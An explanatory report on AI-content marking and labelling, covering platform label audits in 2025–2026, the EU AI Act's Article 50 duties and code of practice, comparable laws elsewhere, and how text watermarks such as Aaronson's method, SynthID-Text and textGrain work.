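LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but they missed content from different companies. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. A platform that missed one of the three companies would be expected to score 67% if each company's tools had made about a third of the files. If Mantzarlis had made half of the files with Meta's tools, LinkedIn would have scored about 50% with the same software.

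The same assumption makes Instagram's result look even worse. If about 35 of its 105 images came from Meta AI, its parent company's generator, Instagram labelled at most 15 of those 35.

Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits, and Google had begun adding C2PA metadata more consistently. Some of the change in scores could come from the choice of files, since the first audit included content from TikTok's in-app tool and the second used only three other companies' tools. But the change of sample makes TikTok's improvement more convincing. In October it labelled nothing made outside its own app, and in March it labelled about a third of a sample made entirely with other companies' tools.

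### A new test in September 2026

*Drowning in AI Slop*, by researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, is the main platform audit since the EU's marking rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. The researchers asked ten AI tools for a very realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. They got nine images and eight videos, because some tools could make only one of the two. On 21 September they posted all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube, using an empty account and the standard settings. They looked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

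The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Here are the results next to Indicator's:

| Platform | Indicator, October 2025 | Indicator, March 2026 | *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | No lower than in March | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | Below 55% | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 55% | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | Only content from its own tool | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
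| X | Not tested | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | Lower than in March | About half | 63% (5 of 8 videos) |

The September percentages are rough, because one more labelled video would have raised YouTube's score from 63% to 75%. The mix of tools also differs from Indicator's. The researchers gave Luma and Kling AI, two video and image generators, the same weight as ChatGPT, which far more people use. They also used a single harmless prompt, so the test can't show whether platforms treat a faked picture of a war the same way as a picture of a pedestrian.

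Instagram's improvement is too large for the mix of tools to explain. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies in Indicator's March audit. It also labelled all 11 files that had verifiable Content Credentials. In March IPTC had concluded that Instagram did not seem to read C2PA metadata, so Meta very probably added support for it between the two tests. Instagram also labelled six of the eight videos, whereas in March Meta could automatically label only still images.

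YouTube's results are less consistent. It labelled everything from OpenAI in March, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video, even though the video had valid Content Credentials. The researchers made that video with Sora 2 through OpenAI's Playground, a website where developers try out its models. OpenAI had apparently closed the gap that the Post found in the developer version of Sora, but only shortly before 24 September, the date it had set for shutting that version down.

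Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* also appeared after the rules took effect, but it covers AI companies' detectors rather than platforms' labels. It reports a joint test with the human rights organisation WITNESS, in which Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

### Which step failed

The researchers found visible watermarks but no machine-readable marks in Luma's image and video. Platforms did not label five of the seven uploads of these files. Instagram labelled the image, and YouTube labelled the video, perhaps because YouTube's detection software looks for other signs of AI.

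**Mark unread.** This was the most common failure in September. The other 15 files all had machine-readable marks when the researchers posted them, and platforms labelled 34 of those 52 uploads (65%). The 23 misses break down as follows:

| Platform | Missed, no machine-readable mark | Missed despite a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1 | 2 |
| TikTok | 2 | 5 |
| X | 2 | 8 |
| YouTube | 0 | 3 |
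| Total | 5 | 18 |

Better marking by the generators could have prevented at most five of the 23 failures, because the other 18 involved content that already carried marks that the platform could have found.

The same mark can work on one platform and fail on another. Meta AI marks its images with an unsigned metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed in March. In September, that field was still the only mark on Meta AI's image, and TikTok labelled the image but X did not.

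Even platforms that read Content Credentials don't read them from every company. X labelled the files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but missed those from Adobe and CapCut, although the researchers could verify the credentials in all six companies' files. TikTok missed both OpenAI files and the Runway image. A company that follows the common standard may therefore still have to check whether its marks work on each platform.

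AI-generated content can lose its mark when platforms strip metadata, which they do partly for privacy and partly out of habit. Fast Company Middle East's *AI labels were supposed to help users spot fakes* traces the habit to the early web, when platforms needed to save every byte. Saving space is a weak reason now because a credential is tiny compared with even a short video.

In September the researchers downloaded their own posts where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original metadata was gone. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect generally survived, which is good evidence for using a watermark as well as metadata. TikTok had also begun adding its own metadata and Content Credentials to the downloaded file whenever it labelled a post, so another platform could recognise the content even if the original mark had disappeared. YouTube did this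 for only some posts.

The upload device also affected the results of Indicator's March audit, perhaps because a phone app and a website process the same file differently, for example by compressing it before the platform checks it for marks. If so, engineers who test their system only on a laptop could fail to notice that it misses the same picture when someone posts it from a phone.

In a sample of posts from August 2026, viewers could see 82% of YouTube's AI labels and 60% of Instagram's without opening anything. TikTok and X showed all of theirs directly. An upload test that counts every label therefore overstates how many labels people notice on YouTube and Instagram.

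### Posts already in people's feeds

Upload tests favour the platforms because the tester posts an original file and doesn't try to hide that AI made it. Posts that ordinary users see may be copies of copies, or may come from someone who removed the marks on purpose.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, looked at top search results on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. About half of the TikTok posts with AI-generated imagery had a label, as did 23% of those on Instagram. The Instagram figure represents three of only 13 posts, so it is weak evidence on its own. AI Forensics also counted disclosures in captions, and found that TikTok users often buried theirs in a long list of hashtags.

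The August 2026 sample in *Drowning in AI Slop* is much larger, with 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers found the posts by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen concerned subjects where fakes can do serious harm, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five concerned AI itself, such as "madewithai". Three of the researchers then checked 500 of the posts by eye for deepfakes, which they defined as realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine.

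The 400 posts from the riskier searches included 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of them (33%) had a label from the platform or the creator. With so few cases, the true labeling rate for deepfakes of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to nearly 50%. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The researchers also had to judge which posts were generated or manipulated without knowing how they were made. They counted a post only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five of the posts they did not count had an AI label. The sample also leaves out posts the platforms had already deleted.

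Still, 33% is far below the 61% from the same team's upload test. The two figures come from different content, so the gap doesn't measure how many marks disappear before a post reaches a feed. But a good upload score may overstate the share of harmful fakes that viewers will see labelled. Even if platforms got better at reading intact marks, much of the problem of unlabelled fakes would remain.

The researchers also found signs of progress. On Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where they could tell who had added a label, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels in the full sample and the platforms had added the rest. Earlier audits had found that most labels came from creators. On YouTube, the share of videos with a label rose sharply among those uploaded from July 2026, soon after the company introduced its new detection system. This may reflect better detection, but a rise in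 AI uploads could have contributed.

Disclosure looks much worse in advertising. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged about one in 11 ad files as containing AI-generated media and judged that 70% of those were meant to look real. The company has a commercial interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its software could be wrong about many of these ads. But even if half the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%.

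### Too difficult, or too low a priority?

The companies said little in public about these results. Google told the Post that Content Credentials were one part of its approach and that adoption would take time. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not reply to the Post, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. After Indicator's first audit, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok gave information only on background. They did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress that would improve.

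Labeling improved, though Instagram took longer than the other platforms. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helps lead C2PA, had also expected platforms to show more labels in the months after the first audit. He said many platforms were already reading C2PA data but sometimes used it internally without showing it to users. An outside tester can't tell such a platform from one that never read the data.

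Experts disagreed about how much of the failure was technical. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI said labelling might be harder than expected, but she wanted companies to name the specific obstacles so that others could help, rather than use complexity "as a shield for inaction". Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor who co-founded a deepfake detection company, took the results as a sign that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". After the second audit, Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, argued that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

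"Tomorrow" is an exaggeration, since Google's and OpenAI's files use different versions of the standard and a careless rule can mislabel real photographs, as Meta's did in 2024. But for files that still have their marks, Quinn and Farid's argument is stronger. LinkedIn recognised everything from two companies and nothing from the third, which looks much more like unfinished software than an unsolved problem. Instagram's result rose from 14% to 82% in six months, apparently because it began reading metadata that had been available all along. Technical difficulty is a much better excuse for missing content that has lost its marks or never had any.

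David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, concluded from the March results that the tested companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Given the September results, that seems too harsh a description of what the companies eventually did. But by then they were also preparing for binding rules in California and the EU, so the results don't show that voluntary promises were enough.

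## How the EU made marking a legal duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark what their generators produce. It also requires some people and organisations that use those generators to label what they publish. But a platform that only shows its users' posts has neither duty. In the September audit, most of the unlabelled uploads carried marks that the platforms had missed.

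### What generators must mark

In the Act, a provider is a company that supplies an AI system under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to put a machine-readable mark on the output and make the output detectable as generated or manipulated by AI.

The duty can apply to providers that aren't European or don't charge for their product. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that it also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, although use that a company could not foresee is not enough on its own.

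When an app runs on another company's model, the app's provider is usually the company whose name is on the app. This could close a large gap, because most such apps in the 2025 survey of image generators did not mark their pictures. Providers may rely on a mark that the model's developer adds, but they are responsible if it is missing. Open-source generators are not exempt, though users can still switch the mark off.

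The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing, does not substantially alter the user's input, or is authorised by law for fighting crime. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also excludes source code, output that only machines will process, and working material in film production, though not the finished film.

The exception for standard editing will probably cause the most arguments. Removing a speck from a photograph set off Meta's "Made with AI" label in 2024, but a company could reasonably treat that as standard editing. Swapping a politician's face clearly needs a mark. Replacing a grey sky with a sunset is harder to classify. If companies classify such edits differently, platforms will again receive marks that mean different things.

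The law goes well beyond the White House pledge, except on platforms:

| | White House pledge, 2023 | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Content to mark | Sound and images | Sound, images, video and text |
| Generators | New ones more powerful than those already on the market | Any that make synthetic content, with narrow exceptions |
| Obviously artificial content | Exempt | Needs a mark but usually no label |
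| Deadline | None | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older generators |
| Labels | No promise | Required for deepfakes and some text |
| Platforms that host posts | No promise | No duty |
| Penalty | None | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or more |

### Who has to show a label

The duty to label falls on deployers, the organisations and professionals that use an AI system. They must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

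The EU's definition of "deepfake" is broader than the everyday one. According to the European Commission, the content must closely resemble its subject, the subject must be something that exists or plausibly could, and the content must falsely appear authentic. A photorealistic picture of an invented politician could therefore count. Audience expectations also matter, so special effects in a film usually don't count. If a deepfake is part of an obviously satirical or artistic work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

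The exception for text is much wider. A publisher needs no label if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for the text and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. Checking the spelling is not enough. A newspaper that properly edits an AI-written article can publish it without telling readers that AI wrote it. Media companies that sign the EU's transparency code can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

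Viewers must get the information no later than when they first see or hear the content, without needing a special tool or taking any extra step. A deployer therefore can't rely on the generator's invisible mark. A notice in a menu or a collapsed description, where Instagram and YouTube put some of their labels, presumably wouldn't be enough either.

The law also leaves out many people who post AI content. Google must mark the tornado clip made with Gemini Omni, but the person who made it doesn't have to label it if they post it for fun. The Commission treats posting even a deepfake on social media as a personal activity if the person isn't acting professionally. Someone who regularly earns money from such clips does have to label them.

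Reposting is another gap, because people who receive AI-generated content and had no authority over the use of the AI system that made it are not deployers. The Facebook page that posted the fake Haifa footage may have copied it from TikTok. If so, Article 50 would not require the page to label the video today.

### What platforms still don't have to do

Under the European Commission's guidelines, platforms and broadcasters are not deployers if they only pass on content that others made. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but they are not liable under the AI Act if they don't. Article 50 would therefore not stop platforms from stripping Content Credentials, as all eight did in The Washington Post's test.

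An advertiser must make sure that viewers see a label, but Instagram decides whether its own "AI info" label goes on the post or in a menu, so even an honest advertiser can't rely on that label. The Commission advises deployers who depend on other companies for distribution to take proportionate measures, such as putting display conditions in their contracts. Few small businesses can negotiate a contract with Meta, Instagram's owner, so the simplest solution is to put the label in the picture or video itself.

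A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. It lists labelling deepfakes as one possible measure, but platforms may choose others. A platform that offers its own generator also has the same marking duty as any other provider, so Meta has to mark pictures from Meta AI, even though it doesn't have to label pictures that its users made elsewhere.

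### Fines and enforcers

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

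National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. The Commission calls this a limited role. It covers few systems, but they appear to include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, so one office will supervise the most important generators. A newspaper that uses ChatGPT would still answer to its national authority.

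In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office more detailed powers. The office can demand information, inspect a company's premises and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, for instance on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order to fix a breach. Before ruling against a company, the office must send it preliminary findings. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act on a request from a national authority.

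A journalist who finds unmarked AI-generated content can now take the evidence to an authority that can order the company to fix it, whereas outsiders who found a company breaking the 2023 pledge could only publish their findings.

### What the transparency code asks for

Article 50 does not specify which kind of mark to use. Independent experts filled in the details in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. The code's first section covers marks and detectors for providers, and the second covers labels for deployers.

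Providers that sign must normally mark images, audio, video and formatted documents with both an invisible watermark and digitally signed, time-stamped metadata that records whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The drafters required both because they concluded that no single technique was yet effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark.

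A provider may use other techniques, even a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that they work at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. This flexibility is useful while the technology is changing, but it also lets companies choose their own tests, and Meta's watermark did not perform as the company had claimed when Reuters tested it by cropping.

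The code does not name C2PA as the required format, but IPTC interprets its references to "relevant standards" for richer metadata as meaning C2PA and related metadata. The requirement for a signature rules out relying on the unsigned field that Meta AI used in September.

Signatories must also provide a detector for every kind of mark they use. It must be free, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests if the service is expensive to run. Detectors for content that the general public may see must be open to everyone. The result must show whether it came from metadata, a watermark or another method. A company can retire a detector only if its replacement still recognises older content.

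Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must get free access with no limit on requests. Google's public SynthID Detector has daily limits, so Google needs another arrangement for these groups. Platforms are not on the list, although they would need to check millions of uploads.

The difference between what signatories "will" do and what the code only encourages is important throughout:

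| Subject | Required | Only encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | The name of the AI system and its company; the kind of edit AI made |
| Existing metadata | Try to keep it when a user puts a marked file into the generator | Keep it on the signatory's own platform or search engine |
| Detectors | A free detector for each kind of mark | Detectors built into platforms |
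| Visible labels | Nothing in the providers' section | A button that lets users add a label when they generate content |

The code is weaker than the 2023 pledge on one point, because it only encourages marks that identify the service or model, whereas the companies had agreed that marks should do so. This makes little practical difference, since the certificate behind signed metadata usually identifies the company. The third column matters more for viewers. Google, Meta and Microsoft all run large platforms and have signed the providers' section, but in signing it they did not promise to keep the metadata in files that people upload.

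Under the code, deployers may use a free EU icon or an equivalent label of their own, and can use a spoken disclaimer if the content is only audio, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*. A common icon could reduce the confusion researchers have found about what labels mean. But if Instagram keeps "AI info" and YouTube keeps its own wording, a viewer will see the EU icon on an advertisement and a different label on the next post.

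### What signing changes

According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July 2026 that the code adequately covers the relevant duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. These decisions let signatories rely on the code anywhere in the EU to show that they comply.

The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says authorities will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove that its own methods are adequate. It may have to compare them with the code point by point and can expect more requests for information, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. For a company that already uses C2PA and SynthID, signing is probably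 less work.

Signing the code creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, and the code's drafters describe adherence as less than conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that sign have to accept a whole section, not just the commitments they like. They can withdraw by sending a letter, but Article 50 still applies to them, whereas a company that withdrew from the White House pledge would have had no remaining duty under it.

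### Who signed and who didn't

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and roughly half of them were small and recent companies, according to the European Commission. Signatories of the providers' section include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere, the video company Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. The official list has since grown to at least 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, and some organisations have signed both.

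The providers' section does not include Amazon, Apple, Adobe, xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Runway, ElevenLabs, Inflection or TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Five of the seven companies that made the original White House pledge have signed, all but Amazon and Inflection.

A company's failure to sign the code is weak evidence that it doesn't mark its content. Among the companies that didn't sign, Adobe helped found C2PA, and Apple and ElevenLabs have agreed to use SynthID. The September audit found valid Content Credentials in files from two others, xAI's Grok and Runway. These companies may have wanted to avoid the code's other commitments, such as the free detector, or may prefer to make their own case to the authorities. Midjourney is a greater concern because it also didn't join the White House pledge and its images are popular, although the 2025 survey found marks in them.

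A very different group has signed the deployers' section, including the airline Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the luxury brand Bulgari and many small agencies and news sites. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only the providers' section. Signing the deployers' section would have committed Meta to labelling only what it publishes itself, not what Instagram's users post.

### The argument over more rules

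Google signed on 24 July but criticised the approach in the same announcement. Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work with EU institutions, argued that more complicated rules could harm Europe's competitiveness while the technology was still developing. She also warned that too many overlapping AI labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear context.

The Commission argues that people need to know when AI made something to make informed decisions, and that this knowledge reduces deception and fraud and protects trust in information. It also argues that common methods are better for companies than proving their compliance separately to different national authorities. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), published a day after the code, backed the code's ambition but asked the authorities to stay flexible about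 the limits of current techniques.

Google's worry about too many labels is reasonable but applies to only a small part of the law. Article 50 requires marks on nearly all AI-generated content, but viewers never see them. It requires visible labels only for deepfakes and unreviewed text on public matters. Labels could overlap on an advertisement that has both an EU icon and the platform's own label. But in the August 2026 sample, two-thirds of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects had no label, so too few labels seem a bigger problem at present than too many.

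The point about complexity applies more strongly to small companies. Google already had a watermark, a detector and signed metadata, whereas a start-up has to buy or borrow all three. The drafters tried to make this easier by letting companies use other companies' marks and detectors, which may also lead more start-ups to use Google's SynthID.

### The four-month delay

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply. It gave providers of generators already on the EU market until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark. The EU said providers needed time to adapt without disrupting the market.

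The four-month delay applied only to generators already on the EU market before 2 August. Generators that first reached the market on or after that date had to mark their output immediately, and deployers had to label deepfakes from 2 August whatever tool they used. During those four months, an advertising agency could therefore have a duty to label a deepfake from a generator that did not yet have to mark it. Nobody has to mark or label content from before 2 August.

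The extra time is hard to justify for the largest companies, because the AI Act had been in force since August 2024 and the 2023 signatories had promised to develop marks a year before that. The extra time makes more sense for smaller companies, because the final code came out less than eight weeks before Article 50 began to apply.

### What had changed by 2 December

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had added marks or opened detectors before the deadline. In the September audit, only the two files from Luma had no machine-readable marks. Luma may not have been breaking the law, since generators already on the market had more than two months left to comply.

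The deadline also affected companies that did mark their output. Because Meta had signed the code, it had to add digitally signed metadata to Meta AI's images by 2 December or show that another method worked equally well. Businesses in the EU whose apps still used older OpenAI image models that don't add the current marks to images had to add marks themselves by the deadline or switch to a newer model.

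Detectors were further behind. Indicator and WITNESS had found them for fewer than half the companies they tested. Some of the others may still have been within the transition period, so the test is better evidence of how much work remained than of how many broke the law.

The authorities had mostly published guidance. The Commission had issued guidelines, and *Transparency obligations*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, set out the duties for companies. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explained that the delay did not cover the duty to label deepfakes. On the day of the deadline, Jarovsky described the new duty and the possible fines but no enforcement case. It was too early to expect one for older generators, since the marking duty had only just begun to apply to them.

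### Laws in other countries

China's labelling measures, South Korea's AI Basic Act and India's amended IT rules made marks or labels compulsory before the EU's Article 50 did. A 2025 amendment gave California's AI Transparency Act the same starting date as Article 50.

| Place | In force | Who must act | Duties of platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Generators, platforms, app stores and users | Check files for marks and label AI content |
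| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Companies that develop AI or offer AI products | None for simply hosting posts |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Services that help people make or share AI content | Large ones must ask uploaders about AI use, check the answers and show labels |
| California | 2 August 2026 for generators; 1 January 2027 for large platforms | Generators with more than a million monthly users; large platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file and not knowingly strip it |

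China, India and California all address the step that Article 50 leaves out. China's rules are the broadest because they also require users to declare AI content when they post it. California's are narrower, covering images, video and audio but not text, but they most directly address the failure in The Washington Post's test. From January 2027, they would prohibit large platforms from knowingly removing standard Content Credentials from uploads.

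South Korea's law is closer to the EU's in that it places no duties on platforms, but it puts less pressure on companies. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

There is some evidence that these laws change products. For example, Google made Gemini's visible logo optional in most places but not in China. The same generator can therefore put a visible label on a picture in one country and only invisible marks on it in another. If someone reposts the invisibly marked picture abroad, whether viewers see a label again depends on the platform.

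## Text watermarks before and after the law

The EU's law made the most obvious difference for text. The 2023 pledge covered only sound and images, and OpenAI kept a working text watermark out of ChatGPT for about three years. After Article 50 extended the duty to text, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to watermark their models' writing.

Text has no pixels to adjust, and it loses any metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words.

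### Aaronson's method

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could reasonably be "overcast" or "grey". The software already uses random numbers to choose, so a company can replace them with numbers it can recompute later.

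The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way to do this while working at OpenAI. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, dates the idea to autumn 2022 and believes it was the first watermark proposed for large language models. Aaronson never published a paper on it, but Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, set out the formulas. For each new token, the software does the following:

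1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for every candidate. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always give the same numbers.
2. It raises each candidate's r to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that candidate.
3. It picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p).

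Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%, and the key produces r = 0.5 for "overcast" and r = 0.9 for "grey". The software compares 0.5^1.25 ≈ 0.42 with 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 and writes "grey". If r for "overcast" had been 0.7, its result would have been 0.64, and the software would have written "overcast".

The exponent preserves the model's probabilities. Picking the token with the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. Sander and colleagues describe this as a race in which each token runs a random distance, −ln(r), at speed p. Each token wins with probability exactly p, so "overcast" is still chosen 80% of the time across many different contexts.

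The detector uses the key to recompute r for each token in a passage, then adds up −ln(1 − r). A token adds 0.69 to the total when its r is 0.5 and 4.6 when its r is 0.99, so a passage gets a high total if its tokens tend to have values of r close to 1. The detector doesn't require the prompt or the model's probabilities, which is essential because someone who finds a suspicious essay rarely has the prompt.

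### A passage of 200 tokens

If a person wrote the passage, the values of r are unrelated to the choice of words. Each token then scores 1 on average, so 200 tokens score about 200 in total, with a standard deviation of about 14. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector should report a watermark only if the total exceeds about 234.

Suppose a model with the watermark wrote the passage, and at 100 of the 200 positions it had two equally good options. When p is the same for both, the software takes the option with the larger r. The larger of two random numbers tends to be closer to 1 than a single random number, so the average score at these positions rises from 1 to 1.5. At the other 100 positions the model had only one sensible token, so r had no influence and the average stays at 1. The passage scores 250 on average, and the detector catches about 85% of such passages.

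If the model has more than one plausible option at only 40 positions, the average total is 220, which is below the threshold, and the detector catches about 16% of such texts.

| Positions with an even two-way choice | Average total | Share caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, or text by a person | 200 | 1% |
| 40 of 200 | 220 | 16% |
| 100 of 200 | 250 | 85% |

Real choices vary more than this. A token that the model picks from four equally likely options scores about 2.1 on average, while an 80-to-20 choice such as "overcast" or "grey" averages about 1.4. A detector will always do worse on text with few choices. In Anthropic's example, only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so a watermark can't influence the choice.

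Longer passages are easier to detect because the extra score grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows only with its square root. With 400 tokens and 200 even choices, the detector would catch more than 99% of watermarked passages.

### How SynthID-Text and textGrain differ

Aaronson's method makes a chatbot give the same answer each time a user asks the same question, because the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token. Each answer is a fair sample from the model, but a user who wants ten different slogans won't get them by repeating the request.

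Google's SynthID-Text keeps some of the ordinary randomness. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the software first draws several candidate tokens at random from the model's probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number for each candidate, called the g-value. A knockout tournament compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher g-value each time. The detector recomputes the g-values of the tokens in a passage and averages them.

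If the model gives one word an 80% chance and another 20%, the two candidates in a single match are the same word 68% of the time, and the key then makes no difference. More rounds give the key more influence and make the watermark easier to detect. Google's method has one setting that leaves the distribution of any single answer unchanged and another that gives a stronger signal but shifts the probabilities of words.

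OpenAI's textGrain sets an explicit limit on the key's influence. The limit is a fraction β of the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is: H(P) = −Σ p ln p. An even two-way choice has an entropy of about 0.69, and a forced choice has none. In Aaronson's method the key removes all of it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe what OpenAI's software does instead:

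1. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random numbers, one for each block in each of several columns.
2. It works out how likely each block should be in each column. Blocks with high numbers become more likely, but averaged over the columns every block must keep its original probability, and the key may remove no more than the fraction β of the entropy.
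3. It takes one column, draws a block from it and then draws a token from the block, using fresh random numbers.

In symbols, the second step chooses the probabilities π(b, j) for block b and column j that maximise

Σ π(b, j) G(b, j), subject to D(π ‖ P × 1/m) ≤ βH(P)

Here G contains the table's numbers adjusted to a common scale, m is the number of columns, and D measures how much the choice of block depends on the column. If β is 0, there is no watermark. A larger β makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes repeated answers more alike.

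Some trade-off between detectability and variety is unavoidable. Sander and colleagues prove that a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities cannot yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. OpenAI has to choose how much variety to give up, and the best setting for an essay may not suit a list of slogans.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also found that textGrain can be harder to detect than Aaronson's method after heavy editing. They studied very long texts in which only a small share of tokens still had the watermark and the model had been fairly sure of most words. With a fixed number of columns, the best possible detector for Aaronson's method sometimes works where the best possible one for textGrain fails. They attribute this to the small table, because they could construct another watermark that removed the same entropy and did not have the problem. These results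 apply as texts grow without limit, so they are of little use for predicting what happens with a 300-word email.

Three companies have compared the methods, and each found its own at or near the top. OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the others it tested, including SynthID-Text. Sander and colleagues at Meta tested 200-token answers from an open model at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With variety held equal, their TextSeal2 detected 91%, against 89% for both SynthID-Text and textGrain. Its lead was much larger with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. In that test, TextSeal2 detected 89%, against 67% for textGrain and 50% for SynthID-Text. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* then introduced a watermark that detected more than any of the other three in Mistral's own tests. The methods are probably close in ordinary use,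 and their ranking can depend on which test a company chooses.

### The tool OpenAI held back

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the method at OpenAI. By August 2024 the company's watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Staff disagreed about whether to release them.

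Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike a watermark and leave for a competitor without one. They had some evidence for this from a survey of ChatGPT users, reported by the Journal and quoted by Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, and 69% thought that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations.

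Survey answers don't always predict what people will do, but even a fraction of that 30% would have been a large commercial loss. Andrew Ng predicted this pressure in 2023. The survey question assumed a rival without watermarks, and a law that applies to every company removes that rival, at least where the law is in force.

OpenAI gave other reasons in 2024. It worried that a detector would wrongly flag many people at ChatGPT's scale, that users could easily remove a watermark, and that watermarking could affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing help. These problems are real, and OpenAI's 2026 tests confirmed that editing is a serious one. But the company could have watermarked the text and restricted access to the detector, as Google did and as OpenAI itself did two years later, so the commercial explanation is more convincing than the technical ones.

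Withholding the tool did not violate the White House pledge, which did not cover text. Aaronson had hoped that California would require every company to use watermarks, which would remove the disadvantage of going first, but the state's law did not cover text either.

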